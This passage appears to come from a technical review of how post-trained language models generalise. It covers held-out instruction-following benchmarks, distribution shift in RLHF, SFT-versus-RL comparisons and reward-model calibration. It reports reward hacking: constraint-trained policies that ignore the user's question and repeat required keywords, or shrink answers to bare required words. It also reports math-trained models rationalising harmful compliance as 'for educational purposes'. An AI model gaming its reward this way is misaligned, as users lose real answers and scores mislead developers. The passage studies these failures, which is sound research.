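| Reasoning | BIG-Bench Hard | 67.9 → 66.0 | AGIEval | 56.2 → 59.3 |
| Mathematics | MATH | 31.5 → 43.7 | DeepMind Mathematics | 32.3 → 35.4 |
| Coding | HumanEval | 86.2 → 83.9 | BigCodeBench | 11.5 → 7.4 |
| Following instructions | IFEval | 72.8 → 82.4 | IFEval-OOD | 17.6 → 24.3 |

The two columns of scores are not directly comparable because Lambert and colleagues designed the unseen tasks separately, worded them more like real requests, and in several cases picked harder benchmarks. The changes in each score are more informative. In mathematics, the development score rose by 12.2 points and the unseen score by 3.1, and Lambert and colleagues concluded that they had overfitted to MATH to some extent. They suspect that a formatting habit caused the gap. MATH often requires answers in LaTeX, a typesetting language,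 and the trained models also used it on DeepMind Mathematics, where it interfered with their reasoning and caused answer extraction to fail. The models' mathematical ability may therefore have improved more than the unseen score shows.

Scores on the unseen suite can also change which version of a model is chosen. Between fine-tuning and the end of training, the 70-billion-parameter model's HumanEval score fell from 92.9 to 92.4, while its BigCodeBench score rose from 12.2 to 21.6. Anyone choosing by HumanEval alone would have kept the earlier version. The BigCodeBench scores are noisy because the set has only 148 problems, and the smaller model's drop from 11.5 to 7.4 amounts to about six of them.

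The suites included no unseen benchmark for safety, so there was no way to check whether choices about safety data had overfitted to the development tests. An unseen suite also becomes less useful as a held-out test once its results are published, because the next project's developers then know which skills it covers and how models fail on it. All six example constraints that Lambert and colleagues print from IFEval-OOD appear again in IFBench, which several of the same researchers released the following year.

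### IFBench and new constraints

IFEval, a benchmark from 2023, has 541 prompts, each with one to three constraints that a short program can check. The constraints come from 25 templates, such as a maximum number of sentences. Since the same programs can supply rewards, developers soon began to train on these templates. Tülu 3's data includes 29,980 synthetic examples written to cover all 25. *Learn the Directions, Normalize the Gains*, from October 2026, trains on those examples and tests on IFEval. The test prompts are new but use the same kinds of constraint as the training examples, so a high score is evidence only of how well a model follows those kinds.

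Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench so that the training and test prompts use different constraint templates. They wrote 29 new templates for training, called IFTrain, and 58 for testing. For most of the test templates, they attached constraints to user messages withheld from the public release of WildChat, and people checked that each constraint suited its message. This produced 300 test prompts. One constraint requires two statements for every question, and another requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet.

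The training prompts came from Tülu 3's fine-tuning data, with one or more constraints from IFTrain and IFEval attached to each. The policy was trained with GRPO, writing 16 responses to each prompt and earning a reward for the constraints it satisfied. Other runs added a reward model's score or applied the same training to a Qwen model that had only been pretrained. The last column gives length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares the two models' answers to ordinary requests.

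| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu-3-8B-DPO, the starting point | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Tülu-3-8B, the published final model | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 |
| Starting point plus constraint training | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| The same with a reward model added | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |
| Pretrained Qwen2.5-7B plus constraint training | 87.8 | 53.7 | 1.1 |

The paper's introduction reports that Tülu-3-8B rose from 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and from 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. The paper's tables give the final IFBench score as 44.6 and list 45.9 as the score of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, so the introduction probably has the wrong figure. The 1.3-point difference matters little, since a score of 45% on 300 prompts has a standard error of about 2.9 points. The choice of baseline matters more, because training began from the DPO version. Measured from that version, the gains due to constraint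 training are 11.1 points on IFEval and 19.1 on IFBench.

The training and test templates overlap in places. Both lists contain a constraint that puts a given keyword at a given position in a given sentence. Other templates are similar but not identical. For example, a training template asks for one palindrome and a test template asks for ten. With 300 prompts and 58 templates, each template accounts for about five prompts, or 1.7 points of the score. One duplicate therefore can't explain a gain of 19 points, but a number of similar templates could explain part of it. Goldstein and colleagues describe IFTrain as designed to mimic the constraints of IFEval and IFBench. Near duplicates should be removed among templates as well as among prompts.

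Pyatkin and colleagues also used IFBench to compare training settings, including how many constraints to attach to each prompt. Some of the final score may therefore reflect choices that happened to suit IFBench's 58 templates. A third set of templates, kept for a single final test, would have avoided this.

Two further experiments held out something other than a template. In the first, training and test prompts used the same templates with different numbers. For example, limits on the number of sentences were between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in testing. Policies trained this way scored consistently lower on IFEval than policies trained on the test range. Policies trained on a wider range that included the test values did as well as those trained on the test range, and often better. Policies can therefore do worse on unfamiliar numbers even when they have trained on the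 template. A random split would miss this because it would draw both sets of numbers from the same range.

In the second experiment, they left one category of IFEval constraints out of training at a time. Omitting length or keyword constraints reduced the IFEval score the most, while omitting constraints on letter case or format hardly changed it, with a score of 89.65. The starting model had less to learn about case and format, since it already satisfied 82.9% of case constraints and 94.2% of format constraints, compared with 79.3% for keywords and 68.6% for length. That could explain the small effect, but so could transfer from training on the other constraints. Scores for the omitted category alone, before and after each run, would help to separate the two explanations.

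### Overfitting or harder constraints

When IFBench appeared in 2025, many models scored above 80% on IFEval, while leading ones such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. However, they had deliberately looked for challenging constraints for IFBench, and writing words in alphabetical order is harder than keeping to ten sentences, even for someone who has practised neither. The lower scores on IFBench could therefore be due to overfitting, harder constraints, or both.

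Lambert and colleagues repeated Tülu 3's supervised fine-tuning without their synthetic "persona" data, which included the examples built on IFEval's templates. They tested the models trained with and without this data on IFEval and on IFEval-OOD, which has 52 constraints that are not among IFEval's 25.

| Fine-tuning data | IFEval | IFEval-OOD | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| With persona data | 72.8 | 17.6 | 55.2 |
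| Without persona data | 53.6 | 18.0 | 35.6 |

The persona data raised the IFEval score by 19.2 points but did not improve performance on new constraints, which is good evidence of overfitting to templates. Without that data, the model still scored 35.6 points lower on IFEval-OOD than on IFEval, and much of that difference probably comes from harder constraints. Other training data may have contained instructions like IFEval's, so the split between 20 points of overfitting and 36 of difficulty is only approximate. Later training stages raised the IFEval-OOD score to 24.3, so the test was not simply too hard to show improvement.

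The same comparison has a different result for Pyatkin and colleagues' reinforcement learning run. The model's score rose by more points on IFBench than on IFEval, so the training clearly helped with new constraints. But IFEval had less room for improvement. Training cut failures by 59% on IFEval, from 18.9% of prompts to 7.8%, and by 26% on IFBench, from 74.5% to 55.4%. By that measure, training was still more effective on familiar constraints, though neither points gained nor failures removed is obviously the right measure.

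The new benchmark, IFBench, is most useful for comparing models, because its difficulty is then the same for all of them. After constraint training, a model that started from pretrained Llama 3.1 8B and reasoned before answering scored 88.2 on IFEval and 54.1 on IFBench. One that started from Tülu-3-8B-DPO scored 92.2 and 44.6. Choosing between them by IFEval score would have selected the model that was worse at new constraints by almost 10 points. In another comparison, Pyatkin and colleagues trained the same starting model on the same constraints with GRPO and with DPO. The GRPO model scored 10 points higher on IFEval but only 1.3 points higher on IFBench, which is well within sampling error.

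In *VERIF*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that reinforcement learning on a few types of constraint can help with others. They trained the fine-tuned version of Tülu 3 on about 22,000 instructions with five types of constraint: length, keywords, format, content and style. Scores improved on most of IFEval's constraint types, including some that the training data did not cover. The score on the third turn of Multi-IF, a multilingual benchmark of longer conversations, also rose from 40.3 to 54.0, although the training data was single-turn and in English. The IFEval types missing from the training data may be easier to learn from related ones than IFBench's are, so the two papers do not necessarily conflict.

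A random division of the templates would test for overfitting more directly. IFEval, IFTrain and IFBench together have 112 templates. Researchers could merge the duplicates, split the templates randomly into two halves, train one policy on each half and test both policies on both halves. Only one of the two policies would have trained on any given template, so differences in difficulty would cancel out. If the policies still scored higher on the templates they had trained on, the gap would measure overfitting.

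### Following constraints at the expense of the task

In the table of IFBench results, the policy improved on both constraint benchmarks, but its AlpacaEval win rate fell from 33.5% to 21.3%. This drop is the largest problem in the table, and even a perfect template split would not have revealed it. IFBench holds out the constraints but keeps the same kind of scorer, a program that checks whether the response obeys them, not whether it does what the user asked. The pretrained Qwen model is an extreme case. It had never been trained for conversation and its win rate was 1.1%, yet it had one of the higher IFBench scores.

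In an example from Pyatkin and colleagues, the user asks how far a flower shop should cut its prices, and wants certain words included and several passages highlighted. The policy ignored the question and repeated the required words in bold over and over. When GPT-4.1 graded responses against the prompts with the constraints removed, the policy scored lower after constraint training than before. Adding the reward model's score to the training reward brought the AlpacaEval win rate back to 31.6%, but most of the gain on IFBench disappeared.

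In the experiment by Peng and colleagues, the AlpacaEval win rate instead rose from 7.9% to 22.0%. Their reward used programs to check some constraints and a language model to judge those about content and style. The language model judged about 78% of the training constraints, so a policy that repeated keywords would have earned much less from this reward. Their starting model also had a far lower win rate than Tülu-3-8B-DPO, so it had more to gain from almost any training that improved its answers.

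LIFT includes the requested content in both the training reward and the test. Each task has requirements for what the document must say, which a language model judges, and constraints on features such as word count and letter case. Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B for 180 steps on either IFTrain or LIFT-Train and tested both policies on five benchmarks, including AdvancedIF and ComplexBench, which come from other research groups and include content requirements.

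| Benchmark | Before training | After IFTrain | After LIFT-Train |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 71.2 | 76.4 | 72.3 |
| IFBench | 27.0 | 43.0 | 27.8 |
| LIFT-Bench | 42.3 | 45.1 | 82.2 |
| AdvancedIF | 39.2 | 37.4 | 40.1 |
| ComplexBench | 32.4 | 31.6 | 32.7 |

Training on each dataset mainly improved scores on the benchmark closest to it. On the two outside benchmarks, which have 1,645 and 1,150 prompts, scores changed by at most 2 points, which could be partly chance. Answer length is clearer evidence that the datasets have different effects. With IFTrain, the median answer to held-out prompts shrank from 114 words to 28.5 by step 180, when the training reward had reached its maximum, and to 18 by step 390. Some responses contained little more than the required words. Training on LIFT-Train did not shorten answers this way, even in a version with short, IFEval-style prompts, which suggests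 that the content requirements explain the difference.

The 40-point gain on LIFT-Bench is still measured with the training reward, because training and testing use the same scoring method, including the judged requirements. The split by topic therefore cannot reveal over-optimisation against the judge.

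## Testing the policy on inputs unlike its training prompts

Users will send a dialogue model requests that its training prompts did not cover. Developers can use shifted test sets to estimate how much gold reward the policy loses on such requests (the shift gap). As with IFBench, though, the score may be lower only because the new inputs are harder.

### Choosing a shift

One way to make a shifted test set is to divide a single dataset by an easily measured feature. Kirk and colleagues split Reddit posts by length, by sentiment and by forum. For the length split, they trained models on posts shorter than the median of 245 words and tested them on longer ones. For the forum split, they trained on r/relationships, which supplied about 60% of the posts, and tested on all the other forums. They divided the preference pairs in the same way, so the reward model had not seen the new kind of post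 either.

Models trained by supervised fine-tuning on relationship problems did about as well on posts from other forums, such as those about dogs or personal finance. The length split was harder than this change of subject, so developers can't judge how severe a shift is just by looking at the prompts.

Another way is to use a second dataset, as Kirk and colleagues did with news articles. This produces a larger shift, but the style, subject and reference summaries all change together, so researchers can't tell which change caused a lower score.

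Kirk and colleagues chose learning rates using validation data from the training distribution, even for the shifted tests, because a developer would not normally have examples of the unfamiliar inputs that users will send later.

### Score, drop and head-to-head win rate

The absolute score on a shifted set is the best guide to which policy would serve those users better. The drop from the in-distribution score is often treated as the measure of generalisation, but it can grow even when a policy improves on every kind of input. Let $J_{\text{in}}$ and $J_{\text{shift}}$ be the gold reward on the two test sets, $\pi_0$ the model before training and $\pi$ the model after it. Then

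$$\text{gap}(\pi)-\text{gap}(\pi_0)=\big[J_{\text{in}}(\pi)-J_{\text{in}}(\pi_0)\big]-\big[J_{\text{shift}}(\pi)-J_{\text{shift}}(\pi_0)\big].$$

The gap between a policy's scores on familiar and new prompts widens when training raises the familiar score more than the new one, even if both improve. For example, hypothetical gains of 30 points on familiar prompts and 20 on new ones would widen the gap by 10 points. The gap can also narrow because the policy gets worse on familiar prompts.

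In a head-to-head comparison, a judge chooses between two policies' responses to the same prompt. This can detect differences that a comparison with a fixed reference response misses. If the reference beats both policies on 70 of 100 prompts, those prompts count as losses for both, even if one policy's answers are much better than the other's.

### RLHF and supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues' paper was the first systematic study of how each stage of RLHF affects results on shifted inputs. Besides their summarisers, they tested instruction-following models from an earlier project, AlpacaFarm. They generated a new in-distribution test set with AlpacaFarm's procedure, so that AlpacaFarm's developers could not have used those prompts to train or choose a model. For the milder shift, they used AlpacaEval, a collection of requests from several public datasets, and for the harder one, they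 used requests with several connected steps, such as sorting emotions into two categories and then explaining each choice.

All the main models started from LLaMA 7B. GPT-4 compared each output with a reference, which was a human-written summary or, for the instructions, a response from an older OpenAI model.

RLHF beat supervised fine-tuning on every test set. Its performance dropped clearly less on the multi-step requests, but on news and AlpacaEval the two methods dropped by about the same amount. In head-to-head comparisons, however, RLHF's win rate against supervised fine-tuning was about 3.5 points higher on AlpacaEval than on the familiar instructions. A developer could therefore conclude that RLHF generalises better or equally well, depending on the measure.

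The researchers also tested best-of-16, which samples 16 responses from the fine-tuned model and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Its performance dropped as much on news as the fine-tuned model's did. If the reward model had become much worse at choosing between summaries, best-of-16 would have dropped more. The reward model's accuracy at predicting human preferences fell only from 75.8% on Reddit summaries to 71.6% on news summaries, and people also agree with each other less often about news summaries.

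GPT-4's ratings are a weaker part of the evidence. To check them, Kirk and colleagues took 25 outputs for each model and test set and had two people label each output. The table gives the percentage of summaries preferred to the reference.

| Model | Reddit, GPT-4 | Reddit, people | News, GPT-4 | News, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40 | 40 | 8 | 30 |
| RLHF | 40 | 48 | 24 | 30 |

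By GPT-4's ratings, the win rate dropped by 32 points for supervised fine-tuning and 16 for RLHF. The order reversed with human ratings, which dropped by 10 points for supervised fine-tuning and 18 for RLHF. A win rate of 30% on 25 inputs has a standard error of about 9 points, so this reversal does not overturn the main results, which used more prompts. But it does mean that a difference in how the judge rates two kinds of text can look like a change in the policy.

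RLHF also made the summaries less varied. Kirk and colleagues sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 inputs and found that summaries of the same input differed much less in wording and meaning after RLHF than after supervised fine-tuning. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, though the effect was smaller. Scoring one response per prompt would not reveal the loss of variety, but a user who asked for another suggestion might notice it.

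A stronger KL penalty reduced variety further and generally lowered the scores, even though the fine-tuned starting model was more varied. For instruction following, the researchers found no meaningful difference in variety, possibly because their measures were designed for short outputs.

### Results with newer models

In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) repeated the Reddit-to-news test with two models newer than LLaMA 7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, using GPT-5-nano as the judge. They compared DPO with two reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and the older PPO (proximal policy optimisation), which Kirk and colleagues had used. The table shows Llama-3.1-8B's win rates against the reference summaries after training on Reddit data only.

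| Training | Reddit | News | Gap | Gain on news over the base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 45.0 | 16.0 | 29.0 | – |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.6 | 36.1 | 23.5 | 20.1 |
| Fine-tuning, then PPO | 44.3 | 59.7 | −15.4 | 43.7 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 62.6 | 58.8 | 3.8 | 42.8 |
| Fine-tuning, then DPO | 89.9 | 58.1 | 31.8 | 42.1 |

PPO, GRPO and DPO finished within 1.6 points of one another on news, which doesn't support Karouzos and colleagues' conclusion that DPO over-specialises to its training domain and that GRPO prevents this. The gaps between Reddit and news scores do support it, but they differ because DPO did far better on Reddit posts, while PPO lost the 15 points that fine-tuning had gained there. The researchers attribute PPO's negative gap partly to forgetting.

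The ranking by gap also differs for the second model, OLMo. When all the training data came from Reddit, DPO's gap was within about a point of zero, while GRPO's was 8.3 points, so it is too early to say that reinforcement learning generalises better than DPO in summarisation.

Adding news articles to the training data helped more than changing the algorithm. Fine-tuning Llama on a mixture of Reddit and news summaries raised its news score from 36.1 to 57.3. Fine-tuning on news summaries written by a larger model raised it to 83.4. After this training, news is no longer a shifted test set for these policies, so a developer who still wants to measure the shift gap needs a different kind of text.

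The highest-scoring models wrote less varied summaries, similar to what Kirk and colleagues found. Llama scored 0.46 for semantic diversity after fine-tuning on Reddit data, but only 0.07 to 0.08 after fine-tuning or offline preference training (such as DPO) on the larger model's summaries. About 10% of the DPO policy's summaries followed a template that began "The article discusses", compared with about 0.2% of summaries by people. The judge compared one summary at a time with its reference, so repetition across summaries could not lower the score.

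A near-zero gap can also come from a judge that overlooks what changed, so a judge for a shifted test needs criteria that fit the new setting. In another experiment, models were trained on answers from the Reddit forum AskEngineers and then tested on questions from AskCulinary. Their scores hardly fell, even though some answers treated cooking as an engineering problem. One explained the vegetables under a roast turkey mainly as a way to stop fat from smoking and catching fire. When Karouzos and colleagues told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style for the forum, Llama's DPO score on cooking questions fell from 61.5 to 57.6.

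### Does reinforcement learning generalise better than fine-tuning?

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) led to a larger debate about supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). Its tasks were a card game and street navigation, which are very different from conversation, but the researchers could change one written rule and keep everything else the same.

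In the card game, the model must combine four card values to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king each counted as 10. The test prompts changed these values to 11, 12 and 13. For navigation, the model trained with compass directions and was tested with relative ones such as "left" and "slightly right". Chu and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3.2-Vision-11B briefly, then continued with either reinforcement learning or more fine-tuning, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the percentage of puzzles solved or of navigation steps chosen correctly under the changed rules.

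| Task | Shared starting point | After reinforcement learning | After more fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards described in text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation from text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation from images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

In all four cases, reinforcement learning improved performance and further fine-tuning reduced it. However, the gains in the card game were small, and even the better policy failed about 85% of the puzzles. The fine-tuned model's navigation score of 1.3% is lower than guessing would likely achieve. The model probably kept giving compass directions, and that habit alone would explain nearly all of its failures.

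Both methods trained on one version of each rule, so "follow the rule in the prompt" and "count every face card as 10" fit the training data equally well. *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, by Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), traces much of fine-tuning's failure to such fixed instructions. When they varied the prompts and included worked reasoning in the training answers, fine-tuning matched or beat reinforcement learning on their benchmarks.

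Reinforcement learning had limits in the original experiments too. It failed when Chu and colleagues skipped the initial fine-tuning, because the base model wrote rambling answers that the checking program could not use. It also could not restore performance under the new rule when it started from a heavily fine-tuned model. The gain depended on how many times the checking program gave the model feedback and let it revise its answer. With equal computation, the gain under the new card rule was 6.0 points with ten rounds of checking but only 0.5 with one.

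The length of training can also change the result. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics solutions with long reasoning. After one pass through the data, the model scored higher on mathematics but lower than before training on following instructions and answering open-ended requests. After eight passes, its scores on both had recovered. Its IFEval score rose from 64.2 before training to 68.9, and its score on graduate-level science questions from 44.1 to 63.3.

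Testing on shifted inputs at one early checkpoint would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion about this model. Not every model recovered. InternLM2.5-20B's IFEval score fell from 51.1 at the start to 46.9 at the end, and Ren and colleagues found that weaker models gained little from the same data or even got worse.

Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, argue that the usual comparison of reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning gives the two methods unequal amounts of data, typically eight responses per problem for reinforcement learning and one for fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 33.8 to 43.8, and fine-tuning on one correct response per problem did less well. Fine-tuning did as well as reinforcement learning when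 it used the same total number of responses, about 138,000, of which about 98,000 had wrong final answers. It did better than reinforcement learning when 90% of the responses came from the policy trained with reinforcement learning and 10% came from a larger model.

This is good evidence that the data explains much of the difference, but not that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning, because most of the best training data came from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. Hou and colleagues also used scores on the non-mathematical tasks to narrow down the mixtures, so those tasks were partly a validation set.

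Answer format may also account for some of the differences. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, the base model scored 9.2% and the reinforcement-learned policy scored 45.7%. A model fine-tuned on the larger model's solutions scored 1.1%, while guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably failed to find an answer in most of the fine-tuned model's responses. Tülu 3's tendency to use LaTeX caused a similar problem on unseen mathematics questions.

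Given these replies, "reinforcement learning generalises" is too broad a rule to rely on. A policy trained on many of its own varied responses may transfer well, but a developer still has to test whether it does.

### How far the gains reach

Most of these experiments use one or two shifts, so they don't show how a gain changes as inputs become less familiar. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, using 44,785 mostly mathematical problems. They used a language model to turn each problem into a vector, so that problems with similar meanings had similar vectors, and grouped the vectors into three clusters. They trained on the 2,000 problems nearest the centre of one cluster. They then ranked the rest by distance from the training problems, divided the ranking into five equal bands and sampled 80 test problems from each.

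| Distance from training problems | Gain, 3-billion-parameter model | Gain, 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest fifth | +2.25 | +7.25 |
| Second | +1.25 | +6.50 |
| Third | 0.00 | +5.00 |
| Fourth | −1.00 | +1.25 |
| Farthest fifth | −3.75 | −2.50 |

The gains in accuracy shrink steadily with distance in both models. If distance had no effect, the five gains for one model would fall in this order by chance only once in 120 tries. The trend is probably real, although the second model is not fully independent confirmation because both models answered the same problems. The evidence that training lowered accuracy in the farthest fifth is much weaker, since the losses there amount to two or three problems out of 80.

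Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment to ask whether an ordinary test split still measures anything for reinforcement learning. They trained one policy on a benchmark's training problems and another directly on its test problems, then gave both the test. Their "oracle performance gap" is the advantage of having trained on the test, as a share of that policy's accuracy:

$$\text{OPG}=\frac{A_{\text{trained on test}}-A_{\text{trained on train}}}{A_{\text{trained on test}}}.$$

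On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.8% before training and 74.0% after training on either the training problems or the test problems. The gap between training on the two sets was at most about 1% on all four main benchmarks. With supervised fine-tuning on MATH, the scores were 42.0% using the training problems and 64.2% using the test problems, a gap of about 35% relative to the higher score.

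Chen and colleagues conclude that the benchmarks are too repetitive for unseen problems to be a meaningful test. But the same benchmarks easily distinguished the two fine-tuned models. A simpler explanation is that the policy memorised little during five passes of reinforcement learning, which rewards only the final answer. The result would then be another small prompt gap, like those in earlier experiments with few passes. Under either explanation, a developer who sees no difference in performance between training and test problems has learned little about performance on problems less like the training ones.

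An average score can also hide which inputs improved. The researchers sorted MATH problems into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate 3-billion-parameter policy on each. On the hardest test problems, the policy trained on the easiest level scored 32.5% and the one trained on the hardest scored 47.5%. Both scored at least 95% on the easiest test problems. The researchers chose each policy's checkpoint by its score on the same test set, so the exact figures are unreliable, but separate scores by difficulty are still more useful than one average. A dialogue test could also report separate scores for short and long conversations, or for simple and ambiguous requests.

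In a last test, Chen and colleagues replaced a familiar rule with an invented one, such as doing addition and subtraction before multiplication and division. The 7-billion-parameter policy's accuracy fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2% on the altered ones, where it often applied the usual rule anyway. They do not report how the model did on the altered problems before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether training caused the drop or the model already had this habit.

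### Safety on unfamiliar inputs

Small shift gaps are especially easy to misread in safety tests. Karouzos and colleagues trained Llama on preference pairs about cybercrime and tested it on requests about violence and physical harm. They scored the model by the share of its responses that OpenAI's moderation service did not flag as unsafe. After GRPO with a reward model trained on the cybercrime pairs, the score rose from 38.4% to 43.9% on cybercrime and from 32.9% to 39.5% on violence.

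The gap was only 4.4 points, slightly smaller than before training. But the policy gave unsafe responses to more than half of the requests in both categories. It had learned too little about refusing cybercrime requests for the experiment to show whether refusal transfers. When a larger model supplied synthetic preferences about violence for training the reward model, the scores rose to 99.8% and 95.6%, but violence was then part of the training data.

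Training on prompts unrelated to harm can also make a model less safe. Ren and colleagues gave their mathematics-trained models the harmful requests in HEx-PHI, a safety benchmark, and found that the models complied more often than before training. In their reasoning, the models would justify answering, for instance by stating that the request was "for educational purposes". Safety declined much more when the training solutions included long reasoning than when they contained only the final steps and answer.

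This was supervised fine-tuning, so it does not establish how often reinforcement learning has the same effect. It does show why a test suite's shifts need to cover more than the skill being trained. Held-out mathematics problems and the shifted tests in science and programming would have shown an improvement in these models, and only a test of harmful requests revealed the damage. For the same reason, good behaviour in a chat-only safety test is weak evidence about a policy that will also use tools to carry out tasks, where an unsafe action may look nothing like an unsafe reply.

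## Testing the reward model on preferences it has not seen

A reward model can also fail on unfamiliar inputs, and its errors affect every policy trained against it. Testing it requires only held-out preference pairs and takes far less computation than training a policy, so developers can compare several reward models before reinforcement learning begins.

### Accuracy and calibration

The loss that trains a reward model comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons published in 1952. It gives the probability that a labeller prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$:

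$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big).$$

Suppose a reward model scores a sympathetic reply to the panicking presenter at 0.9 and a blunt reply at 0.5. The difference of 0.4 means a 60% chance that a labeller prefers the sympathetic reply. If the labeller in the test set did prefer it, the pair counts as correct. Pairwise accuracy is the percentage of held-out pairs that the reward model ranks correctly. It ignores the size of the difference, so a difference of 4 would count the same.

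Calibration does take the difference into account. Among many pairs with a difference of about 0.4, labellers should choose the higher-scoring response about 60% of the time. If they choose it only 50% of the time, the reward model is overconfident. To measure this, Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies (GENIES)*, sort the predictions into $b=5$ bins by probability and compare the average prediction in each bin, $\bar p_i$, with the proportion that were correct, $a_i$:

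$$\text{calibration error}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}(\bar p_i-a_i)^2}.$$

In tests on shifted data, a fine-tuned reward model had a calibration error of 0.37, while random guessing had a calibration error of 0.01. A model that predicts 50% for every pair can be almost perfectly calibrated and still be useless, so developers need to look at accuracy too.

Disagreement among labellers limits how accurate a reward model can be. If 70% of them prefer one reply to another, no reward model can agree with more than 70% of them about that pair. Calibration helps in interpreting accuracy, because a well-calibrated model's accuracy should match its average confidence in the responses it ranks higher. An accuracy of 70% is less worrying if the model's average confidence was 70% than if it was 95%.

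### What a random split leaves shared

If developers divide preference pairs at random, the test pairs may contain responses from the training set. InstructGPT's labellers ranked at least four responses to each prompt, and four responses make six pairs. If each pair has an 80% chance of going into training, the reward model will have seen both responses of a test pair, in other pairings, with probability

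$$(1-0.2^2)^2\approx 92\%.$$

Keeping all of a prompt's pairs together prevents this, but the training and test pairs will still have other things in common.

| Still shared | How to hold it out |
|---|---|
| The kind of prompt | Test on prompts from another source |
| The models that wrote the responses | Have another model, or the policy itself, answer the same prompts |
| The annotators | Have new people label the same pairs |
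| The style of preferred responses | Test on pairs in which the better response lacks the usual style |

Length is an example of a shared style. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports how often the preferred response was the longer one in six datasets. The figure was 59% for Anthropic's helpfulness data and 34% for RAIL, a harmlessness dataset. A reward model that always chose the longer response would therefore beat chance on the first dataset and do much worse than chance on the second. If the helpfulness data were split at random, this rule would help the model in both training and testing.

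### New prompts and new responses

*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two ways test pairs can differ from training pairs. In a prompt shift, the prompts come from a different distribution. In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but the responses come from a different source, such as another language model or a later version of the policy.

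They compared ordinary reward models, which they call explicit, with the implicit ones that come from DPO. A policy trained with DPO can also score responses:

$$r_{\text{DPO}}(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

A response gets a high score if DPO made it much more likely than it was under the starting model. Developers can use these scores to label new pairs without training a separate reward model.

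Lin and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on one of three preference datasets, then tested them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. Averaged over three language models and the three training datasets, the explicit models were 76.6% accurate on the held-out pairs and the implicit ones 76.7%. On the other datasets, accuracy fell to 66.3% and 63.5%, respectively. Testing only on held-out pairs from the training dataset would not have revealed this difference between the two methods. Both methods lost at least 10 points on the other datasets, much more than the 3-point difference between them.

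Part of that loss may come from harder test pairs. The next table gives the accuracy of explicit reward models based on Gemma-2B. The test pairs stay the same within each column, which helps to separate the two causes. GPT-4 labelled the pairs in UltraFeedback, and people labelled those in Arena (votes on pairs of chatbot answers) and HH-RLHF (Anthropic's conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness).

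| Trained on | Tested on UltraFeedback | Tested on Arena | Tested on HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7 | 74.4 | 58.0 |
| Arena | 66.2 | 74.1 | 54.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9 | 67.4 | 70.4 |

The model trained on UltraFeedback scored almost 20 points lower on HH-RLHF than on its own test set. About 12 of those points are due to training on a different dataset, since even the model trained on HH-RLHF reached only 70.4% on HH-RLHF. On Arena, the UltraFeedback model did as well as the one trained on Arena. Arena has far fewer pairs, which may explain why the model trained on it did poorly on UltraFeedback.

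All six dataset changes in the table alter prompts, responses and annotators together. To study a prompt shift, Lin and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles, with preferences from the same labellers. A summary of a news article is also a different kind of response, so prompt and response shifts are hard to separate completely. It is easier to shift only the responses. For this, Lin and colleagues kept UltraFeedback's validation prompts, had two versions of Llama 3 8B write new answers, and had GPT-4 compare them as it had for the original dataset. The implicit reward model did worse than the explicit one under both shifts.

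The difference also affected a trained policy. They started with a DPO policy that had a 10.1% win rate against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval and trained it for two more rounds on new prompts. In each round, the policy wrote eight responses per prompt, and a reward model selected the best and worst as a new preference pair. The final win rate was 13.9% with the explicit reward model and 11.1% with the implicit one. This is one experiment with a small model, but the result is consistent with the accuracies on shifted data.

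### Finding out which rule the reward model learned

A reward model's accuracy can drop on a new dataset without revealing what the model relies on. Clymer and colleagues designed 69 distribution shifts, many of which test whether a model has learned a particular wrong rule. They trained reward models on one kind of instruction and response, then had them choose between a good and a bad response of another kind.

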